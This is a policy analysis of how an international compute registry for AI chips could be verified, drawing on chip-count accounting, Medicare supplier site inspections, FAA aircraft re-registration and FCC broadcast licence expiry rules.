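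The draft sets no standard for whether a cluster is operational, and it hardly needs one, because it lists clusters by what they could compute, whether they are busy, idle or switched off. A cluster that is off may still need close monitoring. If inspectors can't be sure that chips are complying with the rules, the operator must power them down, and someone must then keep verifying that they are off.

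The draft is less clear about what happens to an empty building. Suppose Corran moves all the chips at Millrace to another declared site but keeps the building's power supply and cooling. The next update would no longer list a cluster at Millrace, but the draft doesn't specify whether Millrace would remain a declared facility or whether inspectors could still make routine visits. The draft does have such a rule for chip factories, where monitoring ends once the technical body has satisfactorily overseen the closure or conversion. Data centres need an equivalent rule, and the nuclear distinction between closed-down and decommissioned sites would suit them.

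The required details also leave out the operator. They cover only the hardware, so if Corran sold its hosting contract and left the chips in place, the entry would still be complete and correct. The government would remain responsible under the treaty, but inspectors would have to find out whom to contact. Scher and Thiergart's version of the registry at least records who owns the chips.

### Counting chips from the factory

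Officials could find omissions by comparing declarations with an independent count of the chips that factories make. Scher and Thiergart propose that the main companies in the supply chain register their production facilities with a central verifier and document each transfer of chips and components. They consider new chips comparatively easy to track because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Under the draft treaty, monitors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared cluster, and any plant they couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips.

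With invented numbers, the check would work like this. A country declares 1,000,000 chips in January. Over the next 90 days it receives 60,000 new ones, exports 10,000 and destroys 5,000 under supervision. Its next register should list:

1,000,000 + 60,000 − 10,000 − 5,000 = 1,045,000

If it lists 1,030,000, inspectors need to ask about 15,000 chips. With serial numbers, they could say which ones.

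But if the country had hidden 50,000 chips before January, every later total would still add up. Production records from before the treaty would help, though they show who bought the chips, not where the chips are now. Scher and Thiergart note that millions of AI chips already existed when they wrote and that, as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally.

The draft says that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. By its figures, 100,000 H100s could complete a prohibited training run in under three hours. It argues that old chips will still be worth finding when new ones greatly outnumber them, which will happen soon, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not on their share of the total. It proposes searching several years of sales records, questioning technicians, investigating smugglers, and having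 governments offer to buy chips, including broken ones. The offer to buy seems especially useful because it gives the owner of a forgotten or illegal cluster a reason to come forward.

### Small clusters

An owner could try to stay off the list by keeping chips in groups of 16 and linking them. The draft's definition covers this, since chips that work together count as one cluster wherever they are. The draft also forbids owners from splitting up clusters or rotating chips between sites to avoid monitoring. But violations still have to be detected. A thousand unregistered groups of 16 H100s could in theory reach the 10^24 limit in under a day if they worked together perfectly. According to the draft, clusters below about 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and detection would rely partly on whistleblowers and on monitoring sales.

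Baker and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by setting their threshold at thousands of chips. Their system would intrude on far fewer people, but it could miss a dangerous model running on a small cluster. Neither threshold is clearly right, because the choice depends on how much harm a small cluster can do, which changes as AI improves.

### Commercial and military secrets

Governments and companies may not want foreign inspectors in their data centres. Baker and colleagues reply that a list of sites reveals much less than a description of the work done there. A company's value comes from its finished model and training methods, so a rival gains little from knowing where the company's chips are. An enemy could use the list to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

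That reply works for the register but not for continuous inspection of what the chips are doing. For sensitive sites such as military data centres, the draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. It acknowledges that other countries may see such exceptions as unfair.

The draft also offers the United States and China much more reassurance than it offers other countries. The technical body would have to pass all the information it received to those two governments, unfiltered. If Norway joined, both would receive its complete chip register, but the draft gives Norway no matching right to see theirs.

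The two powers would also have an advantage in inspections. Any member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected undeclared site, and the host would have to give access within 24 hours. But the treaty's executive council would have to approve the inspection unanimously, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. No single country can do that under the chemical weapons treaty. According to the draft, the two powers would probably rely heavily on their own intelligence services. That might be enough for them, but smaller countries would depend on what the two powers chose to share.

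### Honest but late

If a government reports on day 200 that a bankrupt company left 500 H100s in a warehouse, it has broken the treaty by missing the 120-day deadline, even though the treaty is meant to encourage such reports.

The draft has no specific rule for a government that submits its form late. Another member could raise a concern, and the government would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the executive council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, make the government give up hardware or call for sanctions. The draft permits military strikes as a last resort, but only on credible evidence that somebody is trying to build or deploy superintelligence, and a late form alone wouldn't be enough.

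The paper discusses an alternative with staggered deadlines, in which the largest data centres would register within 10 days and smaller ones later. It raises the concern that this would give governments more opportunity to hide chips. But under the existing draft, the search for small clusters is already expected to take about two years, so the main effect of a single deadline would be to put slow governments in violation.

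Baker and colleagues' advice on ambiguous evidence is a better starting point. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, then investigate, and only later demand more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown or partial penalties. For the 500 chips, it would probably be enough to count them, check the sales records and move them to a monitored site. If the government expected sanctions instead, the official who found the warehouse would have a good reason not to report it.

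## Medicare's test of whether a supplier is operational

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some people with disabilities, pays thousands of small companies to supply wheelchairs, walkers and similar equipment. Some of those companies existed only on paper. *Medicare* (2008), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes one whose address was a utility closet containing sand mix, road tar and a large wrench. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, needed a legal test of whether a supplier was really in business, and had to send people to apply it on site.

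Medicare has a legal definition of "operational" for suppliers such as wheelchair shops, and government auditors have published the results of checks against it at suppliers' addresses. Those results can be useful here even though a wheelchair shop has little in common with a data centre.

### The definition and the sign on the door

The definition is in eCFR's *§ 424.502 Definitions*, part of the US government's online code of regulations. In August 2026 it had four parts:

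- The supplier has "a qualified physical practice location". A rented mailbox or a vacant building generally doesn't count.
- It is "open to the public for the purpose of providing health care related services".
- It is "prepared to submit valid Medicare claims", so its paperwork is ready for billing.
- It is "properly staffed, equipped, and stocked" for its type of business. A wheelchair supplier and a laboratory need different things.

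A supplier has to meet all four, but failures can mean very different things. An empty building suggests that there is no business, while a locked door may only mean that the owner is out delivering a hospital bed.

Equipment suppliers must also meet the standards in eCFR's *§ 424.57 Special payment rules for items furnished by DMEPOS suppliers*. They need a permanent visible sign, posted opening hours and someone on site during those hours. Most must open for at least 30 hours a week, have at least 200 square feet of space and not share it with another Medicare supplier. The site can't be in a gated community, and the supplier can't rely entirely on an answering machine during opening hours. These rules apply even to "closed door" businesses that serve only nursing-home residents.

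Each location also needs a $50,000 surety bond, under which a bonding company pays Medicare if the supplier doesn't pay what it owes. The bond rises by $50,000 for each serious sanction or conviction in the previous ten years. A much larger bond could cover Malaysia's planned charge for unused power if a developer didn't pay.

### Registering a van

Because a mobile clinic has no fixed place of treatment, Medicare registers the address where it keeps its vehicles when they are not in use. GAO's *Medicare Program* (2015) explains that this rule also covers portable X-ray suppliers and mobile testing facilities. On Medicare's enrolment form, the CMS-855B, these suppliers must also give the type and identification number of any vehicle in which staff treat patients, but not of vans that only carry equipment for use elsewhere, such as in a doctor's office.

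An inspector can visit the base address and use the vehicle number to check that the van in the garage is the registered one. An empty garage reveals very little, because a busy mobile clinic should be out. The inspector would need to come back in the evening or ask for the day's appointments.

This arrangement depends on the van returning regularly. A data centre in a shipping container might leave its owner's yard once and run elsewhere for three years. Letters sent to the yard would still reach the owner, but an inspector who went there would be unlikely to find the chips.

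### Who gets a visit

CMS sorts types of business into three risk levels to decide how closely to check each supplier. In 2015, doctors and hospitals were limited risk. Laboratories, ambulance companies, portable X-ray suppliers and existing equipment suppliers were moderate risk, and new equipment suppliers were high risk. All of them went through licence checks, but normally only those at moderate or high risk received unannounced visits.

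About 1.65 million of the 1.85 million enrolled providers and suppliers (89%) were limited risk, and GAO expected they would probably never be visited unless their risk level changed. CMS can inspect any of them when it thinks it necessary, under eCFR's *§ 424.517 Onsite review*. Sorting by type of business concentrates visits where fraud is common, but a false entry in a low-risk category could last for years.

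Medicare's renewal process, called revalidation, required equipment suppliers in 2015 to confirm their details every three years and everyone else every five. Equipment suppliers must also report changes within 30 days. Three years between confirmations would be too long for a site like Colossus 1, though.

### Deactivation, revocation and the way back

CMS can deactivate the billing rights of a supplier that stops billing Medicare for a long time. In 2008 the limit was four consecutive quarters without a claim. Missing the renewal deadline could also lead to deactivation. The supplier can get its rights back by sending updated information. According to the law firm Kaufman & Canoles' *When Medicare Pulls the Plug*, deactivation generally doesn't stop a supplier from enrolling again.

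Revocation ends the supplier's billing rights and can bring a ban on re-enrolling for one to ten years. CMS can revoke if a site visit "or other reliable evidence" shows that a supplier is no longer operational, according to the rule's text on FindLaw. It can also revoke if the supplier gave false information on its application. The current rules listed on CustomsMobile also provide for a stay of enrolment and a provisional period of enhanced oversight, which give officials options between taking no action and revoking enrolment.

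Deactivation would also suit a stale registry entry. If Corran had stopped answering letters about Millrace, deactivating the entry would give Corran a reason to reply, and an honest operator would lose little.

A re-enrolment ban works only if officials recognise the company when it comes back. Mondaq's *CMS Expands Consequences of Medicare Revocation* reproduces an example from CMS's guidance. Smith owns XYZ Medical Supplies at 1 Jones Street, and CMS revokes its billing rights because the site isn't operational. Nine months later, Johnson Supplies LLC applies from 1 Jones Street, with Smith as 75% owner. An official who searched only for the company name would miss the revocation. Officials using Norway's data centre register would also have trouble spotting a returning owner, because its form has no question about who owns the operator.

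### Visits to 1,581 suppliers in South Florida

The best test of the operational standard came in late 2006, when teams from the health department's inspector general, CMS and its contractor made unannounced visits to 1,581 equipment suppliers in three South Florida counties. *South Florida Suppliers' Compliance with Medicare Standards* (HHS OIG, 2007) reports the results.

The teams checked whether each supplier had premises, a sign, posted hours and somebody there, and later looked for its telephone number online. They called a supplier inaccessible only after failed visits on two different weekdays, the first between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. and the second during the supplier's posted hours if it had any. If the door was locked on the first visit and a sign said "out on delivery" or "out to lunch" on the second, they went a third time.

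| Result | Suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No premises at the address | 98 | 6% |
| Premises closed on repeated visits | 385 | 24% |
| Premises unlocked but nobody there on repeated visits | 8 | 0.5% |
| Open and staffed, but lacking a sign, posted hours or a listed telephone number | 216 | 14% |
| Met all five requirements | 874 | 55% |

The first three groups add up to 491 suppliers, or 31%. Medicare had approved over $97 million of their claims in the first eleven months of 2006. The claims made these suppliers look very active but couldn't show that anyone had delivered a wheelchair, because suppliers produce the claims themselves.

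Only 6% of the suppliers had no premises, and most of the others in the 31% had a locked door. GAO exaggerated the finding a year later when it wrote that almost a third of the suppliers didn't have an office at their registered address. If a compute registry published one figure for "failed inspections", readers could easily make the same mistake.

The results also leave out chains with 25 or more stores, which would probably have done well, and suppliers already under investigation, which probably wouldn't have. South Florida was also known for this kind of fraud. Medtech Insight's *OIG on medical supplier fraud* reports that when HHS OIG (2008) repeated the exercise with 905 suppliers in Los Angeles County, 13% had no premises or were closed on repeated visits.

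Many of the Florida suppliers had probably passed a visit before, because the contractor normally inspected suppliers when they enrolled and then every three years. In early 2006 it made about 500 visits outside that cycle and revoked the billing rights of 286 suppliers. Many of their premises were vacant or occupied by another business. HHS OIG suspected that suppliers were setting up an office for the inspection and abandoning it afterwards.

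### When nobody is in

Under this test, an honest supplier can lose its income because the owner was out. The owner of a one-person business, for example, has to leave the counter unattended to make deliveries.

The two-visit rule gave some protection, but less than it seems to. The suppliers that failed for being closed or unstaffed had posted opening hours averaging only 26 a week, and the rules at the time set no minimum. The first visit could be at any time between 9 and 5 on a weekday. If all 26 hours fell within that 40-hour period, a randomly timed first visit had a 35% chance of falling outside them.

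Suppose that an honest owner is also out for 10% of the posted hours. The chance of failing each visit would be:

First visit: 0.35 + (0.65 × 0.10) = 41.5%

Second visit: 10%

The owner would fail both visits about 4% of the time if the visits are independent, compared with 1% if both had been during posted hours. For every 1,000 honest suppliers with these habits, about 30 more would therefore fail under the looser timing. That is a good reason to change the timing, but these extra failures are far too few to explain why about a quarter of all the suppliers were closed or unstaffed.

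CMS revoked all 491 suppliers' billing rights from 1 January 2007. In its letters, the contractor said it couldn't complete an inspection and so couldn't verify compliance. It then treated the suppliers as breaking every standard, including ones nobody had checked. American export-control officers would have rated many of these visits "unverified", which seems fairer. A locked door is a good reason to suspend a supplier quickly, but it is weak evidence that the supplier has no insurance.

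### Appeals with no rules of evidence

A supplier that lost its billing rights could submit a plan to correct the problem or ask for a hearing, where it had to show that the revocation was a mistake. The contractor had 15 days to forward a hearing request and the hearing officer had another 90 days to decide, so the process could take about three and a half months.

According to HHS OIG's *South Florida Durable Medical Equipment Suppliers* (2008), 243 of the 491 suppliers had hearings. The hearing officers decided for the supplier in 222 cases (91%). One officer reinstated all 54 suppliers they heard, another 87 of 93, and the third 81 of 96.

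CMS had given the officers deadlines but no criteria for good evidence. The officers generally accepted documents as genuine unless they had a reason not to. Among the reinstated suppliers, 79% submitted photographs and 57% submitted evidence about their premises, such as a lease or an electricity bill. One of the documents was a delivery receipt from a bottled water company. Only 13% submitted a visitor or alarm log, and 13% submitted something like an employee's timesheet.

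A lease shows that a supplier rented an office, but not that anyone was there when the inspector visited. An alarm log might show that someone was, because it can record when the door was unlocked. HHS OIG recommended that suppliers be required to address the actual reason for the revocation and that officers check whether documents were genuine. CMS agreed to consider guidelines, but wanted officers to stay independent and suppliers to remain free to submit whatever they liked.

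By March 2008, CMS had again revoked the billing rights of 111 of the reinstated suppliers, and another 37 were inactive, which together made up most of the group. Prosecutors had charged 18 people connected with 15 of the companies, and 10 of those people had been convicted. This suggests the hearing officers were too trusting, though it doesn't prove that each original revocation was correct. A real shop could have gone out of business in 2007, perhaps because it had lost its Medicare income.

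The other 74 reinstated suppliers still had their billing rights. Some may also have been undetected frauds, but they are the most likely to have been honest businesses that failed the inspection because nobody was in. They make up 15% of the 491, which is too many to treat the appeal as a formality.

CMS also pointed out that the short checklist, which had let the teams visit many suppliers in a few weeks, gave less support for a revocation on appeal than the contractor's full inspection did. A registry could use quick visits to decide where to look, then do a full inspection before revoking anything. It should also decide in advance what evidence would reverse each kind of finding. For example, if an inspector reported that Millrace had no power, Corran should have to produce meter readings to reverse that finding, and its lease would be irrelevant.

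### Two suppliers invented by the auditors

Staff at the door can also make a fake business look real. In spring 2007, undercover GAO investigators set up two equipment suppliers, one in Maryland and one in Virginia. They rented 100-square-foot offices for about $1,000 a month, including a shared secretary, and bought a few props, such as a wheelchair and a bedpan. Agents posed as sales staff, although the companies had no customers or stock.

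The same inspector visited both offices. He worked through a checklist and asked for missing documents, including instructions for patients. CMS then rejected both applications, correctly objecting that the companies hadn't shown they could fill orders or repair equipment.

The investigators responded by sending a repair policy and resending the fake contracts with wholesalers. In the Maryland case, the contractor called the wholesaler's number, which rang on an unattended line in GAO's building. The contractor left a message, received a vague reply and never called again. CMS approved both companies in early 2008. The Virginia company then passed Medicare's billing test with 27 invented claims worth $6,876.34.

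So both companies had met the requirements for premises and staff, which were cheap to provide, but not the requirement that mattered, stock. CMS then accepted documents instead of stock. The contractor could have looked up the wholesaler's phone number independently, rather than calling the one on the application, and asked whether the wholesaler had heard of the customer.

CMS also approved the companies long after the inspector visited their offices in June and September 2007. By then, the investigators no longer had the offices that the inspector had photographed. They had given up both on 1 November and kept only a "virtual office" in each building, which came with mail, the secretary and access to meeting rooms.

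CMS's *Medicare Program; Establishing Additional Medicare Durable Medical Equipment, Prosthetics, Orthotics, and Supplies* (2010) expanded the standards from September 2010, and those 100-square-foot offices would be too small today. But a larger room wouldn't cost a fraudster much more, and one of the real companies GAO describes received $2.2 million for goods it never delivered.

### Checking a million addresses against postal data

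Visiting every address is expensive, so GAO compared Medicare's list with the US Postal Service's by running 980,974 practice addresses from 2013 through a Postal Service tool. The tool flagged 105,234 of them (11%) as vacant, invalid or commercial mailboxes.

A flag was only a reason to look more closely. The auditors took a random sample of 496 flagged addresses and checked them with online maps, web searches and some visits. They used the results to estimate how many of all the flagged addresses were real:

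| Result | Estimated addresses | Share of flagged addresses | Share of all addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially ineligible | 23,400 | 22% | 2.3% |
| Potentially valid | 39,900 | 38% | 4% |
| Impossible to tell | 42,000 | 40% | 4.3% |

The tool therefore flagged more apparently valid addresses than bad ones. One reason was that a hospital can count as a commercial mail receiver because it hands out letters to its staff. If every unclear address were bad, the error rate for the whole list would be about 6.7% instead of 2.3%. Even the higher rate leaves out any bad addresses that the tool didn't flag.

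Most of the 23,400 addresses probably weren't fraudulent. About 19,900 were "invalid", a category that includes typing errors and missing street numbers, and an estimated 17,900 had no claims connected with them. But one provider's "suite" was a box in a mailbox shop, and Medicare had paid that provider about $592,000. Another provider's registered address was a demolished hospital. The auditors saw the empty site in December 2014, but Medicare's contractor revalidated the address the next month.

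CMS already checked addresses with software, which could correct a misspelt street or a wrong postcode but did not flag that a building was gone. In March 2014, CMS also told its contractors to do fewer checks and to confirm addresses mainly by calling the contact person on the application. Applicants who had listed a mailbox as their office confirmed the address when called. GAO's *Medicare Program* (2016) still listed address checks as a weakness.

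Visits didn't always settle the matter either. The auditors went to 30 flagged addresses, chosen because they were nearby, and 11 of the visits were inconclusive. In a separate case, the contractor made seven visits over several years to an equipment supplier registered at a virtual office. On the last visit, in April 2015, the contractor found the supplier in a different suite from the one on file and decided that the supplier was eligible, so the entry only needed correcting.

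### Yearly surveys from 2026

CMS published its latest major changes on 2 December 2025, in a rule that covered supplier enrolment and accreditation, according to the California Hospital Association's *HPA Summary 2026 Home Health and DMEPOS Final Rule* (2025). By June 2026, equipment suppliers needed a new survey and accreditation at least every 12 months, according to the eCFR. The interval had been three years. Private organisations approved by CMS do this work. The definition of "operational" has hardly changed since 2008.

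Annual surveys reduce the time a supplier's abandoned office can go unnoticed, but a supplier can still commit fraud between surveys. The company that received $2.2 million submitted all its false claims between March and July 2006, so it could have started after one annual survey and finished well before the next.

### What would work at a data centre

Some of Medicare's requirements would suit Millrace better than they suit a wheelchair shop, while others would give the wrong answer.

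| Medicare requirement | At a data centre |
|---|---|
| Physical location | Works, if the entry identifies the exact building or hall |
| Equipped and stocked | Works well, because racks, cooling and a large power supply are harder to fake than a few props |
| Ready to bill | Works loosely; being ready to accept computing jobs is the nearest equivalent |
| Sole use of the premises | Fails, because colocation is normal |
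| Open to the public, with no gate | Fails, because a secure site has fences and locked doors |
| Sign and posted hours | Fails, because the machines run all night and the operator may not want a sign |
| Staff present | Fails at sites run by remote control |

Staff presence is the most misleading of these. Millrace could be running at full load with nobody in the building, and a site with no chips could still have a receptionist. Medicare requires someone on the premises partly because patients come in for help. A compute registry needs someone who can answer questions and let an inspector in, and that person could be an hour's drive away. Medicare's telephone rule therefore suits a registry better than its rule on opening hours, and the standard for compute sites would have to set a response time instead of posted hours.

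Matching addresses against other records would also work, but postal data would be a poor choice. The Postal Service flags a building as vacant when it has stopped delivering mail there for more than 90 days. An unattended data centre whose letters go to head office could be flagged while using 20 megawatts. Electricity accounts, generator permits and land records would be better.

Removing an entry would also have a different effect in a compute registry than it does in Medicare. Medicare pays its suppliers, so revocation stops the payments and most of the harm. A compute registry doesn't pay Corran anything. If officials revoked Millrace's registration and deleted the entry, the chips could keep running and the registry would be missing a site the authority knew about. A deactivated or revoked site should therefore stay on the register, marked as such, much as a closed-down nuclear facility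 stays subject to checks.

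## Aircraft and radio registers: renewal, lapse and unattended stations

Revoking a Medicare supplier's billing rights takes a visit, a finding and often a hearing, but two other American agencies can end a registration or licence without any of these. An aircraft's registration with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expires unless the owner renews it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio users, treats a broadcast licence as expired once the station has been off the air for a year.

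### Registering something that moves

An aircraft has no fixed address, so the US register identifies the machine. Each entry describes the aircraft, including the maker's serial number, and lists its registration mark, called an N-number, which the owner paints on the outside. The entry also lists the owner's name and mailing address, which may be thousands of miles from the aircraft.

The serial number stays with the aircraft, but the owner can change the N-number, which is the one visible from outside. The FAA's *Re-Registration and Renewal of Aircraft Registration* (2010), the rule that introduced expiry dates, describes a system that combines the register with radar and satellite data to show the registration status of every aircraft flying on a filed flight plan. Officials using it could spot an unregistered aircraft in the air without knowing where the owner keeps it.

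Owners also have a practical reason to stay registered, because an aircraft can't legally fly without a registration certificate, whereas a server works without one.

### How a third of the entries went wrong

By 2010 the FAA's aircraft register had about 357,000 aircraft, and the agency judged 36.5% of the entries inaccurate. Owners had sold or scrapped their aircraft, moved or died, and nobody had told the FAA, although the law had long required owners to report these changes. Finland's bill relies on similar notices for data centres, and the American experience suggests that notices alone may not keep a register accurate.

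The FAA had also tried asking owners for regular reports. From 1970 to 1978 they had to file one every year, and from 1980 the agency sent them a form if three years passed without certain kinds of registration activity. Many forms were undeliverable or never returned. The FAA had no effective way to deal with these, so it eventually told owners that they didn't need to return the form if nothing had changed. After that, a missing form could mean either that the entry was correct or that the owner had died.

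The FAA could revoke the registration of an owner who failed to report. But it had to mail the revocation order to the same bad address, and many orders came back too. In those cases the FAA left the aircraft on the register, because a new owner might still be flying it and the FAA did not want to give its N-number to a second aircraft.

The 2010 rule made every existing registration expire at some point over three years, and gave new ones a three-year life. If the owner did nothing, the registration ended. The FAA added several steps to protect forgetful owners:

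1. It sent a reminder 180 days before expiry, and another about 60 days before expiry if the owner still hadn't applied.
2. After expiry, it waited 30 days in case an application was still being processed.
3. It then wrote to the owner, if it had a good address, and allowed 60 days for a reply.
4. If no reply came, an examiner cancelled the N-number and the FAA kept it out of use for five years.

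The five-year hold dealt with the old problem of aircraft that were still flying after their registration was cancelled. During those five years, a working aircraft with a cancelled N-number would stand out, and no other aircraft could have the same number. The FAA also kept the old records permanently, so an investigator could still look up an aircraft after its registration was cancelled.

FAA predicted in *Re-Registration and Renewal of Aircraft Registration*, a web page for owners, that at least 100,000 aircraft would not be re-registered. The actual number removed is harder to establish. GAO's *Aviation* (2020) puts the register at about 300,000 aircraft, some 57,000 fewer than in 2010. That ten-year decrease is net of new registrations, so the number removed was probably well above 57,000.

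### How often to ask

To model the effect of the renewal interval, suppose that true entries become untrue at a steady rate of λ per year and that nobody corrects them until the next renewal. An entry that was true at renewal is still true t years later with probability e^(−λt), so its chance of being stale is 1 − e^(−λt).

If renewals fall evenly through the calendar, the entries in the register have every age from zero up to the renewal interval, T. The average stale share is then the average of that chance over the interval:

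(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λT)

With λ = 0.1, roughly one entry in ten becomes inaccurate each year. For renewal every three years, e^(−0.3) is 0.741, so the stale share is 1 − 0.259 ÷ 0.3, or about 14%. The FAA made its own forecasts when choosing a renewal interval.

| Renewal interval | Stale share if λ = 0.1 | FAA's forecast error rate | FAA's forecast cost over 20 years |
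|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | Not given | Not given |
| 3 years | 14% | 5.7% | $29.9 million |
| 5 years | 21% | 12.5% | $13.8 million |
| 7 years | 28% | 21.7% | $7.5 million |

The FAA's error rates are lower, evidently because fewer than one in ten aircraft entries go wrong each year. The rates also rise faster with the renewal interval than the formula predicts. A λ of about 0.04 fits the three-year forecast, but at that rate the formula gives only 13% for seven-year renewal, compared with the FAA's 21.7%. The formula is therefore best used for the general pattern, and an authority should measure its own error rate at each interval if it can.

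Requiring renewal every three years instead of every seven would have left about 50,000 fewer wrong entries. It would have cost an extra $1.1 million a year, including both the owners' time and the agency's, which is only about $22 a year for each wrong entry avoided.

The formula assumes that every entry changes at the same rate, although a half-built data centre is much more likely to change hands than an old one. It also assumes that renewal either corrects a stale entry or removes it, and it ignores changes that owners report between renewals. If owners report half of all changes promptly, λ falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the stale share with yearly renewal falls from 5% to about 2.5%. This reduction is the reason to use event notices together with renewal.

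A false confirmation defeats the method, because the entry stays wrong but gets a recent date. Suppose operators confirm half of the stale entries at each yearly renewal. With λ = 0.1, the stale share settles at about 13%, nearly as bad as with honest renewal every three years. If the same operators give false answers every year, their entries never get corrected.

People may confirm false information because it is easier than correcting it, without meaning to deceive anyone. In 2010 the FAA let aircraft owners renew their registrations online only if nothing had changed. Anyone with a new address had to use a paper form, so an owner in a hurry had an obvious reason to click "no change". A compute registry should make correcting an entry at least as easy as confirming it.

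### From three years to seven

In 2010, some owners asked for a longer registration period, and the FAA refused because it would raise the error rate. Congress overruled the FAA in 2018. According to an FAA notice to the industry, the new law required seven-year registration for noncommercial general aviation, which is roughly private flying. But the FAA couldn't tell from its records which general aviation aircraft were commercial, so it gave all aircraft seven years. FAA's *Increase the Duration of Aircraft Registration* (2022) made the change, which took effect on 23 January 2023.

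So one missing field in the register led to a weaker rule for airliners as well as private planes. To require yearly confirmation from large AI sites and less frequent confirmation from small ones, a compute registry would need to record reliably which sites were large.

The NBAA (2022), which represents business aviation, welcomed the change and said it would greatly reduce the number of renewals waiting for FAA approval. The backlog matters because an owner who has applied on time can still end up with a grounded aircraft if the agency is slow.

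The full effect of the longer registration term on accuracy may not be visible yet. The FAA's *Increase the Duration of Aircraft Registration* (2023) confirms that the term also applies to aircraft that were already registered. A certificate issued in early 2020 would have expired in early 2023 and now lasts until early 2027. Hardly any registrations can have come up for renewal between those dates, so renewals over the next few years should show how many owners the FAA has lost touch with.

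### Renewing an entry that hides the owner

Renewal also can't reveal information that applicants were never asked for. GAO told Congress in April 2024 that applicants could still hide who ultimately owns and controls an aircraft. They might use a shell company, which has no real business, or a trust whose registered owner is an American trustee acting for a foreigner. Some use intermediaries who register aircraft for a fee, or give the address of an agent who accepts mail for many companies.

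These arrangements can be lawful. A trustee might renew on time for decades with a correct name and a working address. The entry would pass every test in the formula above, but a police officer who looked up the aircraft would not learn whose it was.

The FAA generally relies on applicants to certify their own eligibility and doesn't verify key information. GAO made 15 recommendations in 2020, and by its count the FAA had carried out three by April 2024 (Todd, 2024, *US aircraft registration risks remain from efforts to obscure ownership information*). Checking costs money, and the registration fee didn't cover even the existing work. GAO said the FAA was breaking its own policy by not raising the fee to cover current costs (U.S. Senate Caucus on International Narcotics Control, 2024, *Questions for the Record from Senator Charles E. Grassley*).

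For Millrace, the equivalent would be a shell company that signs the yearly form while somebody else decides who uses the chips. Asking Corran the same questions more often wouldn't help, so the registry would have to ask who controls Corran and check the answer against company records or contracts.

### Radio stations with nobody inside

Radio is a closer parallel to a data centre that runs itself. A broadcaster has a transmitter, often on a hill, and a studio that may be elsewhere. The FCC long had very different rules for the two.

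The rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Unattended station operation* lets a station run with nobody at the transmitter if it uses very stable equipment or automated monitoring. The station doesn't need the FCC's approval first, but the licensee remains responsible for it and must have procedures for complying with the rules on emergency alerts. This text dates from 1995.

Until 2018, the FCC required each AM, FM and full-power television station to keep a main studio in or near the community it served (FCC, *Elimination of Main Studio Rule*, 2017). At least two full-time employees, one of them a manager, had to be there during normal business hours. The FCC introduced the requirement in 1939 so that local people could visit the station, complain and take part in programmes.

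By 2017 people rarely visited studios, phoning or emailing instead, and stations were moving their public inspection files onto an FCC website. The FCC also found that the cost of a studio discouraged some broadcasters from starting stations in small towns. It repealed the studio rule by three votes to two, effective 8 January 2018, but still required stations to have a local or toll-free telephone number.

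The FCC found no evidence that a studio's location or staffing affected how well a station served its audience. This is another reason not to require staff on site at a data centre, as long as somebody can come and let an inspector in.

A radio station is also much easier to check than a data centre because anyone nearby with a receiver can tell whether it is broadcasting. An official outside Millrace would need meter readings or an image of the cooling fans to tell whether it was running.

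### Twelve months of silence

A broadcast licence expires if the station transmits nothing for 12 consecutive months. Congress added this rule in 1996, and eCFR's *Discontinuance of operation* states that the licence expires "as a matter of law", regardless of its terms. A station that will be silent for more than 30 days needs temporary permission, but even with permission, its licence still expires after 12 months of silence.

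The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) shows how this works when a station stops broadcasting without notice. WNJC, an AM station in New Jersey, went off the air in March 2023 after losing the lease on its transmitter site. Its owner didn't ask for permission to be silent, and FCC staff found out from online posts. They wrote to the owner on 26 March 2024. The owner admitted on 10 May that the station was silent, and six days later the FCC's Media Bureau declared that the licence had expired in March.

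The owner asked for the licence back. Since 2004 the FCC has been able to reinstate a licence for reasons of "equity and fairness", but it generally does so only if the station's silence had compelling causes beyond the owner's control. It didn't accept the lost lease or the Covid-19 pandemic as such a cause, partly because the owner had no evidence that it had looked for another site. Automatic expiry had settled the licence's status quickly, but the dispute continued until the commissioners rejected the final appeal on 25 November 2025, 20 months after the licence expired.

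### One day on the air

The 12-month rule is easy to get around. According to the lawyers at CommLawBlog, the FCC has held that 24 hours of broadcasting restarts the 12-month period. An owner could therefore keep a licence through an eight-year term with about eight days on the air.

KPCQ, an AM station in Chubbuck, Idaho, came close to doing this. Its record appears in FCC's *Hearing Designation Order and Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2022):

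| Silent | Then on the air |
|---|---|
| 350 days from June 2018 | 2 days |
| 363 days from June 2019 | 1 day |
| 364 days from June 2020 | From 14 June 2021 onwards |

Snake River Radio, the station's owner, kept the station silent for a total of 1,077 of the 1,339 days (80%) that it was the licensee in that licence term. The owner blamed the removal of the station's tower and accidents with construction equipment.

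The first of the Media Bureau's two questions for a hearing was whether the two-day broadcast in June 2019 counted under the 12-month rule. An unauthorised transmission "counts for nothing" under that rule. The owner reported using the licensed equipment, but had also reported that the tower had to come down a year earlier. Without those two days of broadcasting, the station would have been silent for 715 days in a row, and its licence would have expired in 2019.

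The second question was whether the station deserved renewal even if the licence had survived. At renewal, the FCC considers whether the station served the public over the whole term. It had warned in 2001 that a licensee who had been silent for most of a term would face "a very heavy burden".

In April 2023 an administrative law judge found that the station had not been silent for more than 12 months in a row. She also found that it had failed other renewal standards, and renewed its licence for one year instead of the usual eight (Radio Ink, *Christian AM Surrenders License After Tower Site Chaos*). The FCC's Enforcement Bureau challenged the decision. Before anyone ruled, the owner gave up the licence, citing money trouble, the lost site and the short renewal (Venta, 2023, *FCC Report 12/23*). The FCC then cancelled the judge's decision.

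The brief broadcasts preserved the licence, but only for a while. The licensee surrendered it 22 months after the hearing order, and the case ended without a final ruling on whether three days on the air in three years was enough.

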